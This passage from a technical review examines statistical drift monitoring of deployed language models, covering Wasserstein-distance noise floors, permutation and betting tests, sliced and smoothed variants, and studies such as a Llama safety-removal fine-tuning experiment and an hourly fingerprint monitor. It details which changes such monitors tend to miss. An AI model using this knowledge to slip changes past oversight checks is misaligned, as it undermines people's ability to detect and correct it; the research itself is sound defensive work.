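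At 24 dimensions, halving the error takes about 17 million times as many outputs. This figure is a rough guide to scale, not a forecast, because the estimate of 24 dimensions comes from a particular set-up. It uses one embedding model, bge-m3, and 493 to 1,080 outputs from each new model. Each data point joins the embeddings of two competing answers into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the data cover many different prompts. A pair of answers can vary in more ways than a single answer, and answers to many prompts can vary in more ways than answers to one prompt, so a monitor that compares single answers prompt by prompt may well face a lower dimension. Even at 12 dimensions, halving the error would take about 4,000 times as many outputs.

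The range of distances behind the estimate is also narrow. The GPT-4 data contain about 1.6 million pairs of a new and an old output. With a slope of 24, increasing the radius by a factor of only 1.8 would take the number of pairs within it from one to all of them. The slope therefore describes the embeddings at a coarse scale, whereas the n^(−1/d) law concerns finer and finer scales as the sample grows. Because answers of limited length are finite in number, the law must eventually fail for text and the rate must return to n^(−1/2), but no monitor will collect enough long answers to reach that point.

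The same paper shows more directly how high the noise floor can be. In the Chatbot Arena data, the average distance from a GPT-4 data point to its nearest GPT-4 neighbour was 0.871. The nearest data point from Koala-13B, a much weaker model, was slightly closer, at 0.855. Koala-13B had more data points, which gives it more chances of a close match, but the comparison still shows that nearest neighbours are weak evidence of which model wrote an answer. Every transport plan must move each output at least as far as its nearest counterpart in the other sample, so two GPT-4 samples of this size would probably have a W1 of at least 0.8 even if the model had not changed. In the RewardBench 2 data, by contrast, the new model's outputs were about 0.16 from each other and 0.95 from the older models' outputs, which Xiang and colleagues interpret as weaker overlap between the models.

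### Detecting a change is easier than measuring it

To detect a change, a monitor only has to test whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of the distance. A permutation test does this without a formula for the noise floor. Each reshuffled pair of samples has the same sizes and dimension as the real pair, so its distance includes the same floor. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at 5 per cent whether the outputs have one dimension or 24.

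A slowly shrinking floor doesn't necessarily reduce power. If a model passes a test 80 per cent of the time, W2 between two samples of 100 pass-or-fail results averages about 0.20 when nothing has changed, close to the 0.22 that a real fall to 75 per cent would represent. With 10,000 results in each sample, the floor is still 0.06, because W2 between such results shrinks only like n^(−1/4). But W2 here is the square root of the absolute difference between the pass rates, so it ranks the reshuffled samples in the same order as that difference does. A permutation test based on W2 therefore always reaches the same decision as one based on the difference.

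Weed and Bach's results also support this reply. Weed and Bach prove that the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it came from stays close to its average from one sample to the next. Even a high floor may therefore be steady enough for a small rise above it to be noticeable.

In many dimensions, however, the rise itself can be tiny. If every embedding moves by the same amount in the same direction, the squared W2 rises on average by only the square of that amount. Suppose two samples of 1,000 embeddings from an unchanged model are typically 0.9 apart, and an update then shifts every embedding by 0.1. The squared distance rises on average from 0.81 to 0.82, so W2 rises only from 0.900 to about 0.906. A test that compares just the two mean embeddings has a much lower floor. If the embeddings lie about 1 from their mean, chance adds only about 0.002 to the squared distance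 between the means, while the update adds 0.01. This test would easily catch a change that the W2 test might miss.

Ramdas and colleagues doubt that plain Wasserstein distance is a good choice for comparing samples in several dimensions, because its estimation error shrinks at the slow rate n^(−1/d). But they don't measure power, and the pass-or-fail example shows that a slow rate alone doesn't make the distance a poor choice. Tran and Schreuder (2025) study detection directly in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*. They report that the smallest Wasserstein distance a test can reliably detect shrinks like n^(−c/d), where c is some number above 1. So detection is easier than estimation, but it still gets much harder as the dimension grows. If c were 2, for example, halving the smallest detectable distance in 24 dimensions would take about 4,000 times as many outputs,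 compared with about 17 million times as many at the n^(−1/d) rate.

This is a worst-case result: the test must catch every possible change of a given size, including intricate rearrangements that leave the distribution's broad features unchanged. A model that starts to refuse more often, or to write in another language, changes its outputs much more coarsely, and far fewer outputs may be enough to detect that. The permutation test therefore fully solves the problem of false alarms but only partly solves that of power, which still depends on the kind of change.

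### The cost of an exact calculation

Computing time is a separate obstacle. Sorting 10,000 single scores takes roughly 130,000 steps. For embeddings, Ramdas and colleagues say that the number of steps needed to find the best pairing grows at least as the cube of the sample size. That means about a billion steps for samples of 1,000 and a trillion for samples of 10,000, before constant factors. A permutation test with 200 reshuffles has to find the best pairing 201 times, though it can reuse the distances between outputs.

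This is practical for a monitor with a few hundred outputs per prompt, but probably not for one that checks many prompts every hour with thousands of outputs each.

### Simpler comparisons and what they lose

The most direct remedy is to convert each output into a single score. The error then shrinks like n^(−1/2) and the calculation takes little compute, but the monitor can again detect only changes that affect the score.

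**Sliced Wasserstein distance** keeps the embeddings but compares them along one direction at a time. The program draws a random direction and projects every embedding onto it, which turns each output into a single number. It sorts these numbers, computes an ordinary one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, and repeats the procedure for many directions. The sliced distance averages the results. (For W2 and higher orders, the program averages the powers of the distances and takes the root at the end.)

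Tran and Schreuder combine this distance with a permutation test. They prove that the test can detect differences in the averaged one-dimensional W1 that shrink like n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, and that no test can improve on this rate. The number of directions should grow in proportion to the sample size, or the random choice of directions will limit the test's power. In 2,000 comparisons of unchanged 60-dimensional data, with only 50 points in each sample, the false-alarm rate was between 4.8 and 5.0 per cent. By their formula for computation, the test takes about 2.5 billion steps to compare two samples of 1,000 1,024-dimensional embeddings, using 1,000 directions and 200 reshuffles, whereas an exact Wasserstein test would take about 200 billion.

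However, the better rate applies to the sliced distance, which can be small even when the ordinary distance is large. In 1,024 dimensions, a shift along one fixed direction keeps on average only 2.5 per cent of its size when projected onto a random direction. If the embeddings vary equally in all directions, the chance variation is as large along the random direction as along the direction of the shift, so most slices contain very little evidence of the shift.

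Tran and Schreuder's experiments show the same weakness. Their sliced test did worse than three versions of MMD when two bell-shaped distributions differed only in their means. One of those versions used a linear kernel, a similarity measure that compares only means. With samples of 140, adding directions steadily improved the sliced test's power but took more computing time. The test was competitive with MMD, however, when two of 60 coordinates became 2.7 times as variable. It also clearly beat MMD with a Gaussian kernel at distinguishing points on the surface of a five-dimensional ball from points throughout it, though MMD with a Laplace kernel did better still. Comparing means failed on both tasks because the means were equal. The data were artificial, but the results suggest that the sliced test is a reasonable choice when the kind of change is unknown, and a poor one for detecting a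 change only in the mean.

**Entropic smoothing** makes the transport plan easier to compute. The smoothed plan spreads each old output's probability over many new outputs while keeping the average distance moved small, though not as small as possible. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds this plan by starting with a table that has large entries for nearby pairs of outputs and small entries for distant pairs. It rescales the rows to add up to the old probabilities, then the columns to add up to the new ones, and repeats until both match. Each round takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the sample size and runs quickly on graphics processors.

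The stronger the smoothing, the less the result resembles a Wasserstein distance. Ramdas and colleagues show that, at the extreme, the plan spreads every output's probability evenly over all the outputs in the other sample, so its transport cost is the average distance between an old and a new output. Combining this with the average distances within each sample gives the squared energy distance.

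Energy distance is equivalent to MMD with a suitable similarity measure, and the estimation error of MMD doesn't depend on the dimension. Smoothing therefore makes the estimate more stable but loses some of Wasserstein distance's sensitivity to where probability moves. The test may still lack power in high dimensions, because the difference to be detected may become small. In 2015, Ramdas and colleagues described the general behaviour of such tests in high dimensions as largely unknown.

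The user also has to choose the amount of smoothing. Xiang and colleagues scaled the largest distance to 1 and tried smoothing strengths of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. With 1,600 rated answers, the error in their estimate of GPT-4's win rate ranged from 0.042 to 0.054 across the three settings. With 800, it varied more, from 0.080 to 0.116. Weaker smoothing distinguishes better between near and distant outputs but takes longer to compute.

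**Dimension reduction** shortens the embeddings before the comparison. Principal component analysis, the usual method, keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the rest. Xiang and colleagues used it to cut each embedding from 2,048 numbers to 128. When they cut to 64 instead, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076 with one way of combining automatic judges, and from 0.013 to 0.106 with another. For GPT-4, the error stayed at 0.049 with the first and rose from 0.029 to 0.088 with the second.

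Keeping 128 directions speeds up the calculation but barely improves the convergence rate if the outputs vary in only about 24 directions. To approach the n^(−1/2) rate, a monitor would have to keep only one or two directions, and an update may not change the model in the directions with the most variation. In a support tool, most of the variation may come from the customers' topics, so the directions kept may barely show a change in how often the model invents a refund policy.

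Another approach, the projected Wasserstein test, searches for the few directions that best separate the two samples. It was the most powerful method in Tran and Schreuder's experiment with the two more variable coordinates. But the version they ran used half of the data to find the directions, leaving only half for the test, and it was less powerful than the sliced test in the experiment with the ball and its surface.

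**The Gaussian approximation** compares only the means and covariances of the two samples, so it misses any change that leaves these the same. Once they are calculated, the remaining computing time doesn't depend on the number of outputs, n. The errors in the means and covariances shrink like n^(−1/2), but an embedding of 1,024 numbers has 524,800 separate variances and covariances, far too many to estimate accurately from a few hundred outputs. Reducing the embedding to 20 dimensions first leaves 210. Sampling noise makes the approximate distance greater than zero even when the system hasn't changed, so this method also needs a permutation test.

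### Estimating total variation from token probabilities

All of these methods use only a model's finished texts. A monitor that also has access to each token's probability can avoid the problem of dimension, as Price and colleagues show for total variation distance.

Their simplest method draws an answer from model A and multiplies its token probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer, first under A and then under B. An answer that is half as likely under B as under A contributes 0.5 to the estimate, and one that is at least as likely under B contributes zero. The average over many answers is an unbiased estimate of the total variation distance. Because each contribution lies between 0 and 1, about 600 answers are enough to come within 0.05 of the true value with 90 per cent confidence, regardless of answer length or vocabulary size.

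The number of queries needed depends on what the provider reveals. In the formulas below, n is the length of an answer in tokens, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point, and ε is the permitted error. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Access | Queries needed | With n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities for every next token | n/ε² | 200,000 |
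| Probabilities with relative noise σ | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 236,000 if σ = 0.019 |
| One sampled token at a time | n²K/ε² | 2 billion |

Each query returns the next token, or its probabilities, after a chosen partial answer. Even the third row therefore assumes more than ordinary access, since the monitor must be able to make the model continue from any partial answer. Price and colleagues prove that the first rate is the best possible. They leave open whether a better method could improve the third by a factor of up to about n.

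They also tested the approach on two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, running the same weights of a small Qwen model. From 512 answers of 500 tokens per program, they estimated a total variation distance of 0.586. About half of that distance came from answers containing a token that one program ruled out entirely because it fell just outside that program's 20 most likely tokens. Scoring the same answers in different batches lowered the estimate to 0.363 or 0.423. Total variation can therefore detect differences in serving software that many customers wouldn't care about.

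The estimate also has a noise floor. When the returned probabilities vary between queries, the measured distance between a model and itself is above zero. Price and colleagues remove this noise by averaging repeated queries. Systematic errors in the probabilities are worse, because averaging doesn't remove them. The programs' built-in functions for scoring a finished text gave zero probability to 37 per cent of the answers that SGLang had just produced. To get reliable figures, the researchers had to force each program to generate the answers again token by token and record the probabilities as it did so. Somebody who runs the model can do this, but a customer who only receives text from an endpoint can't.

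Where such access exists, the result also puts an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. If no two outputs are more than D apart, W1 is at most D times the total variation distance, because a transport plan can leave all the shared probability in place and move only the rest. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, a total variation of 0.02 means W1 is at most 0.02. The bound is much weaker for the two inference programs, at 0.586, even if the toxicity scores haven't changed at all.

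## Studies that apply Wasserstein distance to language-model outputs

Researchers have mostly used Wasserstein distance to compare language models with people or with other models, and seldom to compare a deployed system's outputs with its own earlier outputs. None of the studies below that use the distance measured how often it would detect a change in such a system or raise a false alarm. The audit by Richter and colleagues, which tests whether two versions' scores differ by more than a tolerance, comes closer. The other studies are useful for monitoring because each required a choice of ground cost, which determines which changes look large.

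### Answers on an ordered scale

Answers on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 10, are the easiest outputs to compare. The scale supplies the ground cost, since an answer of 3 is four steps away from an answer of 7, and nobody needs an embedding. The area between the two cumulative curves is then a sum of nine terms:

W1 = Σ |share of old answers at k or below − share of new answers at k or below|, for k = 1 to 9

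Each term in the sum is the change in one threshold count, which a monitor could also track separately. Czolgowski and Iyasele divide the sum by 9, the largest possible distance. They credit this normalised version to Santurkar and colleagues, who in 2023 compared language models' opinions with American survey answers.

Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three open models how important God is in a person's life. The models answered 100 times for each of 63 personas defined by country, sex, age group and level of education. The researchers compared the answers with those of matching World Values Survey respondents.

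One of the models, Google's Gemma3-12B, answered 7 for nearly every persona, while 39 per cent of Americans answered 10 and another cluster answered 1. Gemma's average W1 for the American personas was 0.293, or about 2.6 steps on the scale. Comparing averages would have shown almost no error, because the average American answer is 6.7.

A model that always gives the same answer can't match a varied population. Its W1 is the average distance between people's answers and that one answer. More than half of Chinese respondents answered 1, and a narrow distribution like this is easier to approximate, so Czolgowski and Iyasele don't read lower distances for Chinese personas as a sign of cultural understanding.

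The study also compares Bielik-11B, a Polish model, before and after fine-tuning on survey answers from the five American groups that it matched worst. The training data left out all questions about religion. After fine-tuning, the model's average distance from those groups on the religious question fell by 16.8 per cent. Across the other 58 personas, the average distance rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant.

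Two opposite changes partly cancelled out in the average. The distance rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas, by an average of 0.077 across all 23, and fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak personas. Fine-tuning had moved Bielik's answers up the scale for all personas, which brought them closer to those of religious populations and further from those of a secular one.

These changes could cancel because each distance was measured from the model to people. Distances from the old Bielik to the new one can't be negative, so they would have added up. If everyone in a group answers 5 and a model's answers all move from 3 to 7, its distance from the group stays at two steps although every answer has moved by four. The triangle inequality does give a lower bound, which shows that Bielik's answers for the Chinese personas moved by at least 0.7 steps on average. But to detect change, a monitor should compare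 the model with its own baseline sample, even if it also measures how far the model is from some ideal.

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether the distances changed across personas, but not how many answers a monitor would need to detect the fine-tuning. They used a single survey question, and some personas had only about ten human respondents. For those personas, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the distance was about 0.30 wide, far wider than the average changes they report.

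Zhang and colleagues, who compared models with people in nine business experiments, show more clearly what the distance adds to a comparison of means. In their closer analysis of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the stronger models, differences in spread accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Wasserstein distance in four experiments, and differences in the mean dominated in two. The other three were mixed. In the four experiments where spread dominated, recording the standard deviation as well as the mean would probably have revealed most of the gap.

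At least two groups of people had done each experiment, usually at different sites, so the researchers could also measure the distance between one human group and another as a benchmark. This distance serves the same purpose as Kaplan's null test on an unchanged model.

One of their tests added the sentence "Explain your reasoning process first" to the instructions, which resembles an update to a system prompt. In a stock-ordering experiment, Llama's average order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 units under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under another. Across the nine experiments, the distance from human answers mostly rose and fell with the error in the mean, while the spread improved in only some cases. A monitor that tracked the average order could therefore have detected this prompt change without Wasserstein distance. Such a monitor is more likely to miss a change in temperature, because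 temperature mainly controls how varied the outputs are.

### An embedding distance inside a drift index

Free text has no natural order, so the ground cost usually comes from an embedding. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, use one to monitor a model that repeatedly revises its own work. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improve its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 rounds. After each round they calculated a Goal Drift Index, which stops the process if the answers move too far from the first ones:

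index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic term compares the embedding of the current answer with that of the original. The distributional term is W1 between a stored set of baseline embeddings and a set of recent ones. The structural term covers features such as length and lists, and the lexical term compares how often each word appears.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold using a small calibration set in which people had labelled answers as drifted or not. They picked the weights that best separated the two groups and the threshold, 0.44, that best balanced missed drift against false alarms. They give the size of this set as six tasks in one part of the paper and 18 in another. Even 18 tasks with three rounds each would provide only 54 observations.

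In the main experiment, the index averaged 0.320 for coding, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness. All three averages are below the threshold, but the standard deviation was about 0.12, so the index for individual tasks could easily have crossed it. A high value does not mean that the answers got worse, since code quality rose by 18 per cent over the same rounds.

The experiment doesn't show whether the Wasserstein term helps, because Sahoo and colleagues report no results for that term alone or for the index without it. The term's weight of 0.29 is weak evidence of its importance, because a weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies. W1 between embeddings can exceed 1, while the other three terms always lie between 0 and 1, and the paper describes no rescaling.

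The W1 term may also duplicate the semantic term. If each set contains one answer and both embeddings have length 1, W1 is the straight-line distance d between the embeddings and the semantic term is d²/4, so the two terms contain the same information. W1 can add information only when the sets contain many answers, for instance by reflecting that the answers have become more alike. If the store gains one answer per round, it never holds more than about 20, which is very few for comparing distributions of embeddings.

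### Larger distances without larger losses

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) is a benchmark of AI-text detectors, programs that try to tell AI writing from human writing. The researchers trained five detectors on answers by people and by ChatGPT, then tested them on answers by five other models. They expected the detectors to do worse on models whose text was further from ChatGPT's, but the results did not support this.

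To measure that distance, they took embeddings from DeBERTa-v3, a model often used to classify text, and reduced them to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis. They then computed W2 with the Gaussian approximation. They measured a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text. The table shows how one detector, based on the language model BERT, performed on a collection of questions from several fields.

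| Model that wrote the text | W2 from ChatGPT's text | Fall in the detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.934 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.822 | −0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.808 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.682 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.633 | 0.033 |

The two closest models caused the largest losses. Across all five detectors, the rank correlation between W2 and the fall in AUROC was −0.369 (p = 0.070) on this collection and −0.322 (p = 0.117) on a set of plain-language explanations. Both correlations have the opposite sign to the one Baidya and colleagues expected, and neither is statistically significant.

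The evidence for a reversed relationship is even weaker than those p-values suggest. Each collection has 25 pairs, from five detectors and five models, but only five different distances, so the pairs aren't independent. With five independent points, only a perfect ordering would be significant at the 5 per cent level. Baidya and colleagues also report a Fréchet distance as a check on W2, but their figures for it are W2 squared, so it ranks the models identically and must give the same correlations.

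The prediction most likely failed because the distances were measured from ChatGPT's text, whereas a detector has to separate AI text from human text. W2 rises whether a model writes more like a person than ChatGPT does, which makes detection harder, or less like one, which makes it easier. The distance from human text might have predicted the losses better, but Baidya and colleagues don't report it.

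The embedding may also be part of the problem. All five detectors share one set of distances, although each relies on different features of the text. The 64 dimensions that vary most may reflect an answer's topic more than its author.

The Gaussian approximation adds two problems. It ignores any difference beyond the means and covariances, and in 64 dimensions the researchers had to estimate 2,080 separate variances and covariances from 200 texts per model in each collection. The Wasserstein formula itself is less likely to be the cause, because Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated from the same Gaussian approximations, was also negatively correlated with the losses, at −0.298 and −0.443. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the experiment with other embeddings, other references and an exact W2.

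The result shows that a monitor shouldn't treat the size of a distance as a measure of harm. If a provider had silently replaced ChatGPT with Qwen2.5 7B, W2 would have been the smallest of the five distances, but the BERT detector would have lost more accuracy than with any of the Llama models. The result doesn't show that W2 misses changes, because the benchmark didn't include a test of whether the distances were larger than chance would produce.

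### When the answers stay the same but the steps change

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as a database or a payment system. Its final answers can stay the same while those steps change. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73 per cent of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which somebody could learn to exploit. To notice this, a monitor has to compare whole runs, which requires a rule for measuring the distance between two runs.

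Narayanan and Nagaraj convert the agent's written reasoning in each run into an embedding. They average the embeddings of the baseline runs (at least 500 for the riskiest agents) and, separately, those of the latest 100 production runs. The drift measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. Drift above a threshold triggers a human review, and drift above 1.5 times the threshold takes the agent out of service.

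The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly drawing one sample of 500 and another of 100 from the baseline runs. In their simulation, the common shortcut of splitting the baseline into two halves of 250 flagged about 90 per cent of the unchanged high-risk agents, against a target of 5 per cent. The shortcut set the threshold too low because an average of 100 runs varies more by chance than an average of 250. A Wasserstein monitor would have the same problem, because its noise floor also depends on the sizes of both samples.

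With matched sample sizes, the monitor flagged all seven simulated agents that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't. But the embeddings were artificial vectors that didn't come from a language model, and the drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The simulation therefore checks the method's arithmetic but provides little evidence of its power to detect drift in real agents.

The measure has two further limits. It compares only averages, so opposite shifts in different runs can cancel out, whereas W1 would detect them. And as Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

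*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes comparing the steps more directly. Its Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, including the edit distance between two sequences of tool calls, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. All of the paper's results come from simulated workflows. None of the 12 measures is a Wasserstein distance, but edit distance could serve as the ground distance for one. W1 would then be the average number of edits per run in the matching of old runs to new ones that needs the fewest edits.

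Edit distance can rank a harmless change above a dangerous one. Suppose a customer-service agent normally looks up the refund policy, checks the order and pays the refund. If it stops looking up the policy, the edit distance is 1. If it only swaps the first two steps, which is harmless, the distance is 2. The designer can correct this by giving a higher weight to deleting the policy check.

### How the ground cost decides which changes look large

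In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) compare language-model outputs in settings such as banking. They run each prompt many times, group answers that mean the same thing, and compare the resulting probabilities with total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Neither measure accounts for how far apart two answers are. Where somebody can assign a severity to each outcome, they account for it separately by computing the expected loss, the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity.

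Total variation ignores any order among the answers. It suits the task of naming the best music album ever, where the answers have no natural order, but is less suitable for classifying a borrower as low, medium or high risk.

A toy version of the second task shows how much W1 depends on the ground cost. A model has always correctly classified a certain borrower as low risk, using the same words each time. An update then changes 10 per cent of its answers. The lender assigns a severity of 0 to the correct answer, 1 to "medium" and 10 to "high", which loses the customer. The table shows W1 for three possible updates.

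| Ground cost between two answers | Reworded, still "low" | "Low" becomes "medium" | "Low" becomes "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the wording differs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 if the category differs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Number of steps on the risk scale | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Difference in severity | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The first two rows show total variation, calculated for texts and for categories. The first ground cost counts a new phrase as much as a lost customer, while the last counts a lost customer ten times as much as a "medium" rating.

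In this example, the expected loss rises by the amounts in the last row, because every changed answer is at least as severe as before. But when some mistakes become rarer and others more common, the expected loss can stay the same while W1 rises. Expected loss is the better measure of whether the system has become more harmful overall, while W1 is better for measuring whether the pattern of severity has changed. Neither measure detects a switch between two mistakes of equal severity, but total variation between categories would.

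Grouping answers is also a choice of ground distance, since it sets the distance between answers in the same group to zero. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for an album in 20 words, 50 runs at the lowest temperature produced 23 different texts, all naming the same album. Total variation between the raw texts would therefore mostly have measured differences in wording.

Grouping can also count a correct answer as an error. In the borrower task, the model sometimes began its answer with "High risk" and then corrected this to "Medium risk". A rule that counts only the first classification would mark those answers wrong, although the model's final classification on that prompt was right every time. A monitor that changed its grouping rule between March and June could therefore report a large change in a model that had stayed the same.

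Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest tracking these distances over time, comparing each period with either the first or the previous one. They didn't test this in their experiments, because they changed the prompts themselves and didn't follow a deployed model over time.

When an embedding model determines the ground cost, it may place answers with different meanings closer together than two wordings of the same answer. Before collecting large samples, a monitoring team can check for this by comparing embedding distances for pairs of outputs that people consider equivalent and pairs they consider importantly different. If the second kind isn't further apart, the Wasserstein distance will give at least as much weight to rewording as to the changes that matter, and collecting more outputs won't fix this.

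## Experiments with distribution tests on deliberately changed models

The most direct way to check whether a test detects change is to alter a model on purpose and see whether the test raises an alarm. Since 2024, several research groups have done this with tests that compare whole distributions. Only Richter and colleagues calculated Wasserstein distance, and no group used it to decide when to raise an alarm. The experiments still show roughly how many answers such tests need and which changes they tend to fail to detect.

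### Betting that the model has changed

Richter and colleagues turn the comparison into a series of bets. An auditor sends each new prompt to the old model and the new one, and scores both answers for one behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. The network learns to give high numbers to the old model's scores and low numbers to the new model's. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each prompt:

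new wealth = wealth × (1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score))

The limit on φ keeps the multiplier above zero. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far and then bets on the next batch. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

Suppose the network has learned to give 0.25 to toxicity scores below 0.3 and −0.25 to all others, which we call toxic. The wealth grows by half when only the new model's answer is toxic, halves when only the old model's answer is, and otherwise stays the same. If an update raises the share of toxic answers from 10 to 30 per cent, and the two models' scores on a prompt are independent, the wealth grows by half on 27 per cent of prompts and halves on 7 per cent. It typically grows by about 6 per cent a prompt and reaches 20 after about 50 prompts.

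If the model has not changed, each of those two outcomes occurs on 9 per cent of prompts, so the average multiplier is 0.09 × 1.5 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1. The average is 1 for any φ, because φ has the same average under two identical score distributions, so the difference averages zero. The network must finish training before the next scores arrive, so its bet can't depend on them. Whatever has happened so far, the next multiplier averages 1, so the average wealth stays at 1 after any number of prompts.

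That property makes the wealth an e-process and limits false alarms. If an auditor testing an unchanged model reached a wealth of 20 more than one time in twenty, stopping at that point would give an average wealth above 1, which is impossible. Ville's inequality is the general form of this argument, and it lets the auditor check the wealth after every batch.

The auditor permits small changes by dividing every multiplier by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance. The test measures change with a learned distance, the largest difference in average φ between the two models that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most 1 + ε before the division. Since 1 + ε never exceeds e^ε, the wealth still averages at most 1, and the false-alarm limit holds.

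Tolerance makes real changes slower to detect. With ε = 0.05, the example would take about 270 prompts instead of 50. A change can also exceed the tolerance without ever raising an alarm. In the example, the learned distance can be almost 0.2, which is above a tolerance of ε = 0.1. But bets can increase the wealth by at most about 6.5 per cent a prompt, while the division shrinks it by about 10 per cent, so the wealth falls towards zero. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects a change above the tolerance assumes that the network's bets keep the wealth growing.

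### How the learned distance relates to Wasserstein distance

W1 is the largest difference in averages that any 1-Lipschitz rule can produce. The learned distance has the same form, except that it limits how large the values of φ may be instead of how steeply they may change from one score to the next.

A network of unlimited capacity could jump from −q to q wherever that increased the learned distance. The learned distance would then be 2q times the total variation distance, which doesn't depend on how far the scores move. A small network trained on a few hundred scores probably learns a smoother function, so its distance would behave more like W1.

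The learned distance therefore depends on the network and on how much data it has been trained on. When Richter and colleagues estimated it for two altered versions of Llama 3, the estimates were still rising when the prompts ran out. A tolerance of 0.05 in W1 means an average movement of 0.05 on the toxicity scale, but the same tolerance in the learned distance has no such direct interpretation. The researchers set their tolerance to the distance produced by a change they considered acceptable.

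### Toxic checkpoints

For the main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B) by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten corrupted versions, or checkpoints, of each model. They then gave the originals and the checkpoints prompts from a public collection that tends to provoke toxic text, and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater.

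The researchers ran the test 48 times on each checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts a run. For Llama, it detected a change in even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. They also compared each of the ten Llama checkpoints with itself, in 24 runs per checkpoint. Nine produced no false alarms and one produced two. Because there were so few runs, the test's mathematical guarantee is better evidence of its false-alarm rate than these counts.

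In a second experiment, which resembled ordinary product development, the researchers fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and describing computer code. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance that a change of sampling settings had produced in the original model. The test flagged all five versions in every run. The most toxic version, fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version that the researchers had deliberately tuned to refuse less.

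Across the variants in this second experiment, mean toxicity, Wasserstein distance and the learned distance all rose together. The mean alone would have revealed the same shifts, so the experiment gives no evidence that using only the mean loses information. It also doesn't show that a test of the mean would have needed as few prompts, because it didn't include one.

Their case against summary scores rests on a constructed example. A bell curve and a Poisson distribution can both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, yet about 16 per cent of the bell curve lies below zero and none of the Poisson distribution does. If scores below zero are unsafe, the mean and standard deviation don't show that only the bell curve includes unsafe scores. The example is correct, but the fine-tuned models did not change in that way.

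The translation experiments fit the same pattern. The researchers scored outputs with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. They set the tolerance at the distance produced by adding worked examples to Llama's prompt, then compared Llama with Aya, a multilingual model.

| | Llama, simple prompt | Llama, with examples | Aya | Did the test flag Aya? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
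| Smaller models | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.297 | Yes, in nearly every run after 100 samples |
| Larger models | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.123 | No, after up to 600 samples |

These mean scores alone were enough to predict both results. Aya's mean was far outside the permitted change among the smaller models and almost exactly at the limit among the larger ones.

Richter and colleagues also object that an estimated Wasserstein distance has no rule for deciding when it is too large. A permutation test supplies that rule for a single comparison, but not for repeated checks as more answers arrive. The main advantage of the betting test is that it allows repeated checks. To illustrate this, the researchers repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. On unchanged models, it gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test gave at most one for any model.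 The difference is in the expected direction but too small to prove much by itself.

### Hourly fingerprints

The betting test needs a behaviour to score, whereas Stability Monitor, built by Leshin and colleagues, tests for any change. It collects a "fingerprint" from an endpoint by sending a fixed set of prompts many times, 800 requests in all, and keeping answers of only a few tokens. It converts each answer into an embedding, calculates the energy distance between old and new answers for each prompt, and adds up the distances. A permutation test then gives a p-value.

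The system compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline and combines the resulting p-values into a running measure of evidence. When this measure passes a threshold, the system declares a change and makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline.

To validate the monitor, the researchers hosted models on their own machine, let the monitor take a few hourly fingerprints, and then changed the models without altering the monitor.

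| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5 14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

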